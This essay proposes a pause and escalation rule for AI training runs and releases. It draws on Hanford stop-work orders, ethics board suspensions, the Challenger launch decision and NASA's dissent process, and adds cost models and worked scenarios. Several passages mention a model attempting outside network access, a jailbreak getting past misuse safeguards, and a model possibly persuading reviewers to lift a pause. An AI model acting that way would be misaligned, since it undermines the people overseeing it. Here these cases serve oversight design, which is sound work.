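Two stops at Hanford's tank farms, where the site stores its waste, give some idea of how long the procedure takes. In the first, one employee stopped some of the work late on a Monday afternoon over the handling of beryllium, a toxic metal. Managers met the employee on Tuesday, and the stop ended by mid-afternoon, according to Exchange Monitor's *Stop Work Order Resolved at Hanford Tank Farm*.

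The other stop lasted far longer. On July 11, 2016, a council of 15 unions ordered work to stop until workers had supplied-air respirators to protect them from chemical vapors. The Stand's *Hanford tank farm work halted by unions over safety concerns* (2016) reports that the council's president said he would not lift the order until respirators were mandatory for all tank farm work. Weapons Complex Monitor's *Hanford Contractor, Labor Group Sign MOU on Stop Worker Order* (2016), published on September 2, more than seven weeks after the order, reports that the council and the contractor had signed an agreement to lift it. Anyone with a respirator could keep working, so the order was closer to a new safety condition than to a complete halt.

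The lack of a deadline at Hanford did no visible harm when one meeting could answer the worker's concern. It mattered more when the two sides disagreed about an expensive, lasting change, because each had a veto and nobody could break the tie. An AI company that copied Hanford's process exactly could leave a run paused for months. The company would need to add a person who decides if the two sides cannot agree by a set time.

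The union representative is still a good choice for the second veto, because the union isn't responsible for the contractor's schedule. At an AI company, the nearest equivalent might be a safety lead whose pay and promotion don't depend on when the model comes out.

### A chair who acts before the board

Research ethics boards have a way to combine one person's speed with a group's judgment. Under 45 CFR 46.113, part of the US rules on federally supported research with human participants, a board can suspend its approval of a study that has departed from the board's requirements or been associated with unexpected serious harm to participants. The board must state its reasons and promptly report the suspension to the researcher, the institution's officials and the government agency concerned.

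The regulation gives this power to the board and doesn't mention its chair acting alone. But a board of busy professors may not meet for weeks, so universities' written policies commonly let the chair suspend a study at once. The study then stays suspended until the full board reviews the decision at a meeting.

The neighboring section, 46.112, has an override rule that would suit AI companies well. A university's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but may not approve one that it hasn't. If an AI company gave its safety panel the same protection, an executive could stop a run the panel had cleared, but could not restart one the panel had kept stopped.

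The arrangement depends on the board being willing to disagree with its chair. Members who respect the chair may confirm a poorly justified suspension out of politeness, which keeps the researcher waiting. Requiring the chair to give a written reason on the first day helps, because the board can then compare that reason with what the investigation has found since.

### The night before Challenger

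On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that Challenger would launch the next morning in near-freezing weather. They feared the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would be too stiff to seal in time. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony from those involved to reconstruct what happened to their objection.

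NASA had a path for escalating such concerns. Contractors reported to Level III project managers at centers such as the Marshall Space Flight Center. Above them were the program manager, Arnold Aldrich, at Level II and the head of space flight, Jesse Moore, at Level I. In a first teleconference at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol's staff suggested a delay. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, recommended alerting Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, later confirmed to the commission that the decision not to escalate had been his.

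A second teleconference began at 8:45. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. George Hardy, another Marshall official, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

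At about 10:30 p.m., Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the break lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went over their evidence again and stopped when they saw they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers. At about 11, Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. The next morning, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

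Hardy would not launch over Thiokol's objection. The weakness was that Thiokol's managers, who had a major customer to answer to, could withdraw the objection without the consent of the people who had raised it. Under a rule like Hanford's, Boisjoly and Thompson would have had to agree before the company changed its advice, or the dispute would have gone up a level.

The burden of proof had also shifted that evening. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. This time, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and the engineers could not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that this was impossible to prove. Even on the day of the accident five of the joints held, so a claim that the seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them. An engineer who must prove that a training run is dangerous has the same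 problem, because a real danger may still cause no harm nine times out of ten.

More time might not have helped. The teleconference ended more than ten hours before the scheduled launch. Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about rough seas, which might keep ships from recovering the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the seals a Level III matter that his level had resolved. He had also waived a formal launch constraint on the joint for six flights in a row, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint.

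Mulloy and Reinartz could keep the dispute to themselves because escalating it depended on how serious they thought it was. A company can avoid this by requiring escalation to the next level whenever a qualified engineer still objects and a manager wants to proceed, however confident the manager is.

Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said the criticism from Marshall had made little difference to him. The commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself "at the urging of Marshall" to accommodate a major customer. The launch director testified that he would not have launched had he known of the 53-degree advice. His claim is plausible because he had less invested in the boosters than Mulloy did, although such a claim is easy to make after an accident.

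### NASA's formal dissent

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after managers declined to get images that might have shown damage to its heat shield. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), a set of training slides, cites both accidents as reasons for having a formal way to object. A team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a dissent.

The dissenter and the decision-maker then write a joint memo that defines the issue, lists the facts they both accept, and sets out each side's position and recommendation. The memo goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is also notified. A dissenter who is unhappy with the answer can appeal all the way to NASA's Administrator. In urgent cases, the two sides can present their arguments orally.

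Notifying two levels directly addresses what went wrong in 1986. Under this rule, a dissent from Reinartz's decision would have gone to Aldrich, and Moore would have known about it too.

But filing a dissent doesn't stop the work. The project manager may "proceed at risk" during the dispute, as long as the higher levels hear about it. NASA's safety chief has a separate power to suspend any operation in an extreme case. This arrangement is reasonable when the dispute concerns a design that will not fly for two years, but on the night before a launch, the dissenter's only protection would be the safety chief's decision to step in.

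NASA (2020) later revised the process. A review team had proposed letting each NASA center settle dissents itself, but the leadership refused because people had to be able to reach the Administrator. The leadership instead let center directors send urgent cases quickly to headquarters, partly so that dissents would not linger. Each center also had to keep a list of its dissents and their status. But a case takes the fast track only if the center director sends it. In 1986 the director of Marshall heard about Thiokol's concern at 7 p.m. and heard at 5 a.m. that it had been resolved, so he would have had little reason to pass it on.

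The same revision changed the name from "Dissenting Opinion" to "Formal Dissent", because "opinion" might suggest something other than data. This could discourage the people NASA most needs to hear from. When NASA officials asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern about the cold, he couldn't, but he had photographs of soot that had leaked past the seals and a sound argument about stiff rubber. An organization should be able to accept "we have no data for these conditions" as a well-supported objection, as the FDA does when it puts a trial on hold because information is missing.

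There is some evidence that people use the process. In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard center, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) each presented an example, including one about the XRISM space telescope and one about a laser. The slides name the cases but don't give the outcomes. Hyde and colleagues also describe "churn", in which disagreement disrupts a project without leading to a decision. They say this most often happens when a program has accepted a risk and the argument drags on because nobody has filed a dissent. People apparently find it easier to keep complaining than to start a formal dispute with their boss.

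*Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group POGO, found few public success stories from dissent channels across US agencies. Successes may be hard to see from outside, since a dissent that improves a valve rarely makes the news. POGO also distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that investigate and settle it. An engineer with a stopped run needs the second kind, because they need an answer.

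In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees used the language of formal dissent in a letter to the interim Administrator, Flying reported. They objected to "rapid and wasteful changes" coming from the White House. NASA's escalation path therefore ended below the people who had made the decision, and adding internal steps cannot fix that.

The Starliner case is more troubling for the dissent process. Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster trouble while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. NASA said in February 2026 that its wish to have two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering and operational decisions. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, investigators described a climate in which people ignored dissenting views and berated safety engineers. NASA did eventually make the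 cautious choice on the largest decision and brought the capsule home empty. Its announcement does not mention formal dissent, so it is unclear whether anyone tried it. Either way, people at NASA had had a written right to object for nearly two decades, and objecting was still uncomfortable.

### What happens to the work in the meantime

| Procedure | Work during the dispute | Who takes the dispute higher | Who can end the stop |
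|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario work refusal | A second, informed worker may do it | Either side | The worker, or an inspector who finds no danger |
| Ontario joint stop | Continues until both certified members agree to stop it | Either member | The two members or an inspector |
| Hanford stop | Stays stopped | The supervisor | The employee and supervisor, or the union representative and management |
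| Ethics board suspension by a chair | Stays suspended | The chair, under a university's policy | Usually the full board |
| NASA formal dissent | May continue at risk | The dissenter | No stop to end |

The procedures that keep work stopped also give someone other than the manager a say in restarting it. The two features belong together because a manager who can restart work alone doesn't have to persuade anyone, and a safety representative who can vote but can't stop the work may end up voting after the damage is done.

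Hanford's rule, with a tie-breaker and a deadline added, is the best starting point for handling an alert about outside systems. NASA's rule is enough for a disagreement about a training method that the company could later reverse.

### Do more steps make people less responsible?

One objection to any such path is that it teaches staff to leave decisions to their superiors, as Claymore's manager did during the Piper Alpha fire. The danger is greatest when staff must ask before they act. At Hanford, employees can stop work without permission, and only the question of whether to restart goes to someone more senior.

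Supervisors might still pass every awkward dispute to the next level, because nobody can blame them for a decision they didn't make. NASA's joint memo makes that harder because both sides have to agree on the facts and write down what they each recommend, which is much more work than simply forwarding the dispute. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* suggests that this preparation may settle the matter before it is escalated, and otherwise makes the next level's decision quicker. A senior person can also send back a dispute that a supervisor has barely tried to resolve, as long as the run stays stopped in the meantime.

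A path with too few steps, on the other hand, could send too many disputes to the board. Suppose a company has 50 disputed stops a year, and each step below the board settles 80 percent of the disputes that reach it. With one step, the board gets ten cases a year. Adding a second step reduces that to two a year, and adding a third reduces it to one every two and a half years. The second step therefore removes eight cases a year from the board's load, and the third removes fewer than two. The third would probably remove even fewer than this, because the disputes that survive two rounds are the hard ones.

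Extra steps can also filter out valid objections. If the engineer has to file each appeal herself, and has a 70 percent chance of continuing each time, she will carry only about a third of her objections through three appeals. A tired engineer is about as likely to drop a correct objection as a false alarm, so the board may be reassured by a short list that leaves out real problems.

The remedy is to move disputes up automatically. If a step ends without agreement, or its time limit passes, the supervisor or a computer system sends the case to the next level. Only the engineer can withdraw her objection, and she must do so in writing. Each additional step then adds time, but she no longer has to keep pushing the case forward herself. If each step is limited to eight hours, two steps take at most 16 hours, which the company can allow for when it sets the length of the pause.

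Ontario's path is short because the inspector is a full-time official whose job includes such disputes. A company's board members don't do this work full time, and they may want a successful launch as much as the managers do. For the few cases that get that far, a company could keep one or two independent directors on call, or an outside evaluator with enough access to read the logs. Whoever takes the role should agree beforehand to answer the phone at night, since Aldrich was awake at 11:30 and one more sentence would have been enough to tell him.

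## A complete pause rule for an AI lab, worked with numbers

An eight-hour step or a pause until 4 p.m. is easier to write into a policy than to justify over four hours or forty. A company can check its choice against its estimates of what it would lose by waiting, how large the danger is and how fast its reviewers work. The values in the following example are invented to illustrate the method, so the results are not recommendations.

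### When to stop waiting

Let *R* be the number of hours a review takes, and let *F*(*T*) be the chance that it finishes within *T* hours. As before, *c* is the cost of an idle hour, *p* the chance that the danger is real and *H* the harm if the run restarts with the danger in place. If the run restarts automatically after *T* hours, finished review or not, the expected loss from one stop is

*c* × E[min(*R*, *T*)] + (1 − *F*(*T*)) × *p* × *H*.

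The first part is the average idle time multiplied by its hourly cost. Idle time ends when the review finishes or the pause reaches its time limit, whichever comes first. The second part is the chance that the run restarts without an answer, multiplied by the expected harm of restarting without one.

Suppose that *T* hours have passed and the review is still open. Another hour costs *c*. Let *h*(*T*) be the chance that the review finishes during that hour. If it does, the company avoids a blind restart, which would have cost *p* × *H* on average. The extra hour is therefore worth buying while *h*(*T*) × *p* × *H* is larger than *c*, and the company should hold the run until the hourly chance of finishing falls to

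*h*(*T*) = *c* / (*p* × *H*).

Calculus gives the same answer. The slope of the expected loss is (1 − *F*(*T*)) × (*c* − *h*(*T*) × *p* × *H*), which is zero at that point.

Suppose an idle hour costs $100,000, the chance of real danger is 2 percent, and the harm would be $500 million. A blind restart then costs $10 million on average, and the threshold is 1 percent an hour. Suppose also that 80 percent of reviews are ordinary and finish at a rate of 10 percent an hour, so they take ten hours on average. The other 20 percent stall, perhaps because nobody can reproduce the behavior, and finish at a rate of 0.2 percent an hour, so they take about three weeks on average. When the run stops, nobody knows which kind of review it will be.

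The chance that an open review closes in the next hour starts at about 8 percent and falls as the ordinary reviews close. It reaches 1 percent after about 39 hours. By then only a fifth of all reviews are still open, and about 92 percent of those are stalled, so waiting another day would idle the chips and resolve few reviews.

| What the company does | Average idle time | Average loss per stop |
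|---|---|---|
| Never pauses | None | $10 million |
| Restarts automatically after 39 hours | 15 hours | $3.5 million |
| Waits for the review, however long it takes | 108 hours | $10.8 million |

Waiting without a time limit is slightly worse than never pausing, even though four in five reviews would finish within about a day. The one in five that stall account for 100 of the 108 hours.

The exact choice of *T* matters little. An automatic restart after one day or three days costs less than 10 percent more than one after 39 hours, so a company could pick whichever time in that range suits its shifts.

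The threshold rule assumes that the hourly chance starts high and falls. In the invented case, the chance starts near zero because the security specialist is on a plane, and jumps when she lands. A manager who applied the rule mechanically would restart the run at 2:26 a.m. When someone knows that help is coming, the company has to compare the loss from waiting with the loss from not waiting.

### Escalating instead of restarting

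Suppose the run stays stopped when the time runs out, and the case goes to a senior person who settles it in 24 hours on average. An open case then adds 24 idle hours, which cost $2.4 million, instead of the $10 million loss expected from a blind restart. The company should escalate when the hourly chance that the ordinary review finishes drops to 1 in 24, about 4 percent. That happens after about 18 hours, and the average loss falls to about $1.8 million.

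In this version the best time to escalate doesn't depend on *p*, *H* or *c*, because idle hours are on both sides of the comparison. An engineer who puts the danger at 10 percent and a manager who puts it at 1 percent can still agree on when to escalate. Companies also have much better data on how long their reviews take than on how much harm an escaped model would do.

Escalation is worth this much only if the senior person settles the case. If she signs a restart without an answer in half the cases she receives, the loss rises to about $3.4 million, almost as much as with the automatic restart. She needs the power to call in specialists and limit the run's tools, as well as to sign a restart.

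If the company escalated after 18 hours, about a third of stops would reach her, or 16 a year in a company with 50 stops a year. If each case also cost $1 million of senior attention, the best time to escalate would be 24 hours, and the loss would rise to $2.1 million. If she needed three days on average to settle a case, the company should wait 34 hours before asking her, and would lose $3 million per stop. If she could settle a case in less than about 12 hours and her attention added no cost, every stop should go to her immediately.

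Changing the chance of danger affects the automatic restart much more. The formula uses *p* and *H* only as a product, so a $1 billion harm at 2 percent gives the same result as a $500 million harm at 4 percent.

| Chance of real danger, with harm of $500 million | Best time for an automatic restart | Loss with that restart | Loss with no pause | Loss when escalating at 18 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
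| 0.1% | At once | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $1.8 million |
| 0.5% | 19 hours | $1.8 million | $2.5 million | $1.8 million |
| 2% | 39 hours | $3.5 million | $10 million | $1.8 million |
| 5% | 54 hours | $6.4 million | $25 million | $1.8 million |
| 10% | Never | $10.8 million | $50 million | $1.8 million |

If a danger is very unlikely or minor, the company would do better not to stop at all, or to let the run restart automatically. When the probability of danger is half a percent, automatic restart and escalation perform about equally well. Above that, escalation does better, and its advantage grows as the probability rises. This supports the earlier preference for keeping work stopped when the alert concerns outside systems.

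### What the model leaves out

The example's largest omission is the chance that the holder won't dare to use the power. In the example, a stop that leads to escalation saves about $8.2 million compared with ignoring the alert. If the holder stops the run for nine alerts in ten, the average loss per alert is $2.6 million. If she stops it for only six in ten, the average loss is $5.1 million. That difference is larger than the company's entire gain from replacing the automatic restart with escalation.

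So a rule that looks better on paper can easily be worse in practice. Suppose engineers always used a pause that ended by itself after 39 hours, but hesitated to start one that would bring in a vice president. The escalating rule would lose its advantage once it deterred them from starting about one pause in five. Nobody has measured how large this effect is at an AI company.

The model also assumes that finished reviews are correct. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags. If reviews missed one real danger in ten, the loss per stop would rise by $1 million under either design.

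The calculation also assumes that stalled cases are no more dangerous than the others. They may well be, since a model's strange behavior can be hard to explain because something is wrong. Suppose the chance of danger is 1 percent in ordinary cases and 6 percent in stalled ones, which keeps the overall average at 2 percent. The best time for an automatic restart changes little, to 38 hours, but the loss from restarting automatically doubles to about $7.2 million because the cases that restart unresolved are the more dangerous ones. The loss from escalating stays at $1.8 million.

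Finally, *H* is a guess, because the harm from an unauthorized intrusion depends on whose systems are affected, and some harms have no sensible price in dollars. A company can use the formula to check whether a conclusion holds across a wide range of guesses, but it will learn nothing if it adjusts *H* until the answer suits its schedule.

### The price of an idle hour

The figure of $100,000 an hour is realistic for a large run in late 2026. The AI company Reflection used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that the cloud company Nebius has charged $9.50 an hour since October 1 for a B300, a chip of the same generation. At that price, Reflection's run would cost about $100,000 an hour.

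That is an on-demand list price, and developers with long contracts probably pay less. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) puts the median on-demand price of the newest chips at $5.45 in November 2026, though that group includes some cheaper cards. At that price, the same run would cost about $57,000 an hour.

Stopping a whole company costs far more. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. That is about $1.7 million an hour, spread across many jobs. At that rate, stopping everything for 18 hours would cost about $31 million, so the scope of a stop deserves at least as much care as its length.

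Rent is only a rough measure of *c*. A company pays for its chips whether or not it uses them, so the loss from a pause is the work they would have done. That loss may be small if another useful job is ready to run, or much larger than the rent if the stopped run is holding up a launch.

### What a technical stop costs

Halting and restarting thousands of chips is probably cheap in itself, since published records show that large runs stop frequently anyway. Managers sometimes cite the expense of doing so as a reason to resist a stop.

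Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training on about 16,000 chips was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or once every 2.8 hours. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned, for example to update software or change the data. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, so the average loss per interruption was less than 17 minutes.

Reflection's newer figures look worse, but they are more useful because they include the slow period after a restart. Its first stage of training used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days and recovered from failures 103 times. Half the time, training resumed within 9.7 minutes. It then typically took another 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of normal speed. Reflection estimates that a typical restart loses roughly an hour in total.

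Only 77 percent of those 21.9 days went into training that Reflection kept, though some of the rest went to other uses of the cluster. After the company fixed its alerts, hardware checks and schedule for saving copies, the share rose to 92.3 percent in the last part of the run.

Engineers also stop runs on purpose to make improvements. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,582 deliberate restarts in three months on the company's training platform, 17.3 percent of all recorded incidents. Many of the platform's 778,135 jobs were presumably small, but large jobs stop too. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance job on 4,864 chips that went through 26 full startups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. Large jobs there usually took six or seven minutes to start, and 15 or more at worst.

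Restarts will probably get faster, because the biggest runs can't work without quick ones. *Leto* (2026) uses an earlier projection that a job on 131,072 chips would fail about every 14 minutes. If each recovery took 88 seconds, recovering would take up more than a tenth of the run. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to cut restart times, and safety pauses benefit from that work.

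In the example, a restart that takes an hour adds $100,000 to the cost of each stop. This raises the loss with escalation from $1.8 million to $1.9 million and doesn't change the best time to escalate. Nearly all of the cost of a pause comes from people working out whether it is safe to continue.

A company can also lend the chips to other work early in a pause, because this adds only about 12 minutes to the restart if the other job releases them on request. On 16,384 chips, Wan and colleagues needed 768 seconds to restart a job that had given up its machines, compared with 65 seconds for one that had kept them. During Reflection's run, other work used the cluster for 1.7 days. If the other work recovers half the value of the idle time, *c* falls by half, and so does the loss from each hour of investigation.

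Some concerns don't need a separate stop. ByteDance holds non-urgent code changes until the next failure interrupts the job. An engineer who wants to add a monitor or replace a doubtful practice task could do the same, and would usually wait only a few hours. Waiting would be a poor response to a possible escape, but it might suit an unwanted behavior that a rollback can remove.

### A one-page rule

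This rule is for a developer that trains large models with tools and has enough staff to keep a reviewer on duty at all hours. The 18-hour and 24-hour limits come from the worked example. The other limits are judgments, and a company should revise all of them once it has its own records.

| Part | Text of the rule |
|---|---|
| Holder | Anyone on monitoring duty, the safety lead and the automatic monitor may stop work. Anyone else may raise a call, and the run stops if nobody on duty clears the call within ten minutes. |
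| Trigger | An alert or observation that the holder cannot explain and that could involve serious harm. The holder does not need to show that the danger is real. |
| Scope | The run, and any other run with the same suspected weakness. Staff save the model's state. Isolated tests for the investigation may continue. |
| Response time | A duty reviewer from outside the run's team answers within 30 minutes, day or night. If the reviewer does not answer, a deputy does. |
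| Initial period | 18 hours from the first stop. The holder writes two or three sentences giving the reason. |
| Default at expiry | Work stays stopped, and the case moves up automatically. |
| Escalation | A senior decision-maker with no responsibility for the run's schedule decides within 24 hours. Disputes go up at once. If the chief executive is a party, the case goes straight to two independent directors, who also have 24 hours. |
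| Renewal | The decision-maker or the directors may extend the pause by up to five days at a time, for new evidence or for a named check that nobody has yet been able to finish. |
| Restart criteria | Either staff know the cause and have fixed it, or the run restarts under limits that would keep the same event from doing serious harm. The holder and reviewer may agree on this during the initial period. A named person signs the conditions. |
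| Override | The decision-maker may overrule the holder in writing. The holder then has two hours to appeal to the directors, and work stays stopped until they answer. |
| Total cap | 14 days from the first stop, including later holds for the same cause. By then the directors choose between a restart, a restart with limits and the end of the project. If they miss the date, work stays stopped and the full board meets within two days. |
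| Protection | Stops do not count in performance reviews. Anyone who alleges bad faith takes the complaint to someone outside the holder's reporting line, after the case has closed. |

The holder can start an 18-hour pause by supplying only a few sentences. After that, the pause continues only if someone else wants it to and says why. This is meant to keep pauses easy to start without letting them last out of habit.

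Organizations can greatly shorten their response times when they try, so getting an answer within thirty minutes at night may be feasible, even if it seems ambitious. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a US government channel for urgent intelligence warnings that opened in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still practices with it, aiming to deliver a message in under ten minutes.

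The reviewer should work from logs rather than talk to the model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar precaution for the person who carries out a pause, in case a model has become persuasive enough to talk them out of it.

The restart criteria also allow the company to contain a problem before explaining it. ByteDance does this with faulty hardware. When one or two machines are suspect, its system removes their whole group, including six or seven healthy machines, because identifying exactly which ones are faulty would keep thousands of others waiting. Dropping a whole family of suspicious practice tasks from a training run could save time in the same way.

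Small companies will struggle with the rule. A developer with 40 employees may have nobody outside the team responsible for a run who can read the run's logs. The company could hire an outside evaluator as the duty reviewer, or accept a shorter total cap with fewer people to approve renewals.

### A false alarm at night

Under this rule, the engineer in the invented case stops the run at 2:25 a.m. and writes that the model tried eleven times to reach an outside address and that she doesn't know why. The sister run on the same software also stops. The duty reviewer answers at 2:50 and finds that the specialist is on a plane, so the specialist's deputy gets the call.

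By 5:25 the deputy has matched the attempts to a software package checking for an update. The deputy fixes this by supplying the package from inside the sandbox, the engineer agrees, and both runs restart before the research manager wakes up. Including an hour for the restart, the main run has lost four hours, which costs $400,000 at the example's prices, not counting the cost of the sister run.

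Without a deputy, the company would have waited for the specialist to land and read the logs, perhaps until 6 p.m. The main run alone would have lost almost 17 hours, at a cost of about $1.7 million, which is more than another specialist's pay for a year.

If the manager had arrived at nine with the question still open, he couldn't have restarted the run. He could have supplied evidence, proposed limits under which the run could continue, or escalated the case immediately. He could also have used the chips for other work. None of these would have required him to persuade the engineer that she was wrong to stop.

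The task's owner still has to remove the cause of the alert, so that people don't get used to dismissing such alerts. The engineer gets a note explaining what her stop revealed.

### A suspected capability and ten days of tests

A tester finds that a half-trained model can break into a well-defended practice network, which earlier versions never did. If the result is real, the model may need much stronger security, and the company may have to change how it trains the model. The tests to determine whether the result is real take ten days.

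The tester stops further training and all internal use of the model. Within an hour, the reviewer sees that reading logs won't answer the question. She already knows that this is one of the stalled cases, which make up a fifth of the total in the pause model. Waiting 18 hours would be pointless, so she sends it up at once. The senior decision-maker approves the test plan and renews the pause for five days. When those days end, the testers report which tests are done, and the decision-maker grants five more days to finish the rest. This leaves more than three days before the total cap.

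Leaving the chips idle for ten days would cost $24 million. With a harm of $500 million, the wait is worth that cost only if the chance of real danger is at least about 5 percent, even if the tests are certain to find it. If the lab lends the chips to other projects and recovers four-fifths of their value, the wait costs $4.8 million and is worth it at a chance of about 1 percent. The renewal should state when the other projects will return the chips.

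The tests may end without a clear answer. After evaluating Astra, OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. Under the model rule, such a result doesn't satisfy the first restart criterion, since nobody has shown that the danger is absent. The directors could still allow training to resume under the second criterion, in isolated environments with the security that the dangerous capability would require. If the company can't build those environments yet, training stays paused or the run ends.

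The 14-day cap is hardest to keep to in this case, because security work can easily take longer and the directors would have to choose before it was done. They could end this run, keep the saved model, and require a new plan before anyone trains it further. That would accurately reflect what has happened, and the team would know it is free to work on something else.

### A dispute between the safety lead and the chief executive

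At 5 p.m. on the day before a launch, the safety lead learns that a new trick gets past the model's protections against misuse in a third of attempts. She stops the release. The chief executive has seen the same results and believes that monitoring after launch will catch the abusers.

Both sides already know the facts, so the initial period has little purpose and the case goes directly to the two independent directors. The executive and the safety lead write a joint memo, as in NASA's dissent process. The model stays unreleased in the meantime, and the directors have until 5 p.m. the next day.

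For a launch, *c* is the cost of delay, and idle chips contribute little to it. If a day's delay costs $5 million and a harmful release would cost $500 million, waiting a day is worthwhile when it has at least a 1 percent chance of preventing that harm. The cost of a harmful release can be higher if anyone can download the model's weights, because the company can't undo the release.

The directors might release the model to a few hundred known customers while engineers work on the trick. If they side with the executive instead, the safety lead can't stop the launch again on the same evidence. If they side with the safety lead, she has to say what would satisfy her, so that the company knows what to work toward.

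The rule is most likely to fail in this case. A chief executive who controls the company can often rewrite the policy, replace the safety lead or find friendlier directors. Some precautions would make that harder to do overnight. The board should have to approve changes to the rule, and nobody should be able to dismiss the safety lead during an open dispute without the directors' consent. The release system could also require a second approval from a director. An executive determined to launch could still get around these measures, but would have to do it in front of several witnesses.

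### What to record

A company needs records to find out whether its rule works and to replace the invented numbers with real ones. Review times matter most for setting the time limit before escalation. Assuming the senior person still takes a day, the company is escalating too early if more than about 4 percent of the cases still open at 18 hours close in the following hour.

| What to record | Pattern that should worry the board |
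|---|---|
| Stops, and unexplained alerts that led to none | Many alerts and many engineering restarts, but hardly any safety stops |
| Time until someone answers, and until someone decides | Slow answers at night, or for one team |
| Expiries without a decision | The same decision-maker misses several |
| Renewals and their reasons | The same unfinished check appears twice |
| Overrides and appeals | Overrides bunch before launch dates or lack a written reason |
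| Restarts outside the rule | A saved copy of a paused run starts up on other machines |
| What happens to holders over the next two years | They leave the duty roster, lose promotions or quit more often than colleagues |

A low number of stops is hard to interpret because the models may be behaving well. ByteDance's deliberate restarts offer a useful comparison. If a company's engineers stop runs every day to make them faster but never for safety, the burden of restarting can't explain the lack of safety stops. Unannounced drills would also help, if the company runs enough of them. With only ten drills, seven stops would be consistent with a true stopping rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

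A high share of false alarms is not a sign of abuse. If each stop has a 2 percent chance of catching a real danger, about 49 in 50 should be false alarms, and a company with 50 stops a year has a better than one-in-three chance of finding no real danger that year. So the rule may be working as intended even if a manager reports that none of last year's stops were justified. Signs of abuse might include one person repeatedly stopping a rival's project, or renewals that continue after every named check has come back clean.

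Evasion is the easiest of these problems to detect automatically, because computing clusters already log what runs on them. Li and colleagues tracked the startup of more than 28,000 jobs in one week on a ByteDance cluster. A similar log could show whether someone had loaded a paused run's saved copy elsewhere under a new name. Any report of this should go to someone outside the research organization.

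Overrides need review even when they are properly documented. Each quarter, an outside reviewer could judge a random sample of overruled stops and dismissed alerts without knowing the original decision. If a company never overrules a stop, its decision-makers may not be examining the cases, and if it overrules nearly all of them, the pause power has little practical effect.

Reprisals are the hardest thing to count. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people who used government dissent channels have occasionally faced retaliation, although most agencies formally forbid it, and that fear of retaliation has often kept others from using them. Stopping a run anonymously is hard, since everyone knows who was on duty. With perhaps a dozen holders a year, there are too few for averages to show much, so someone outside their reporting line should track each person's reviews, pay and assignments. The company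 should also survey its night staff anonymously on whether they would stop a run tomorrow.
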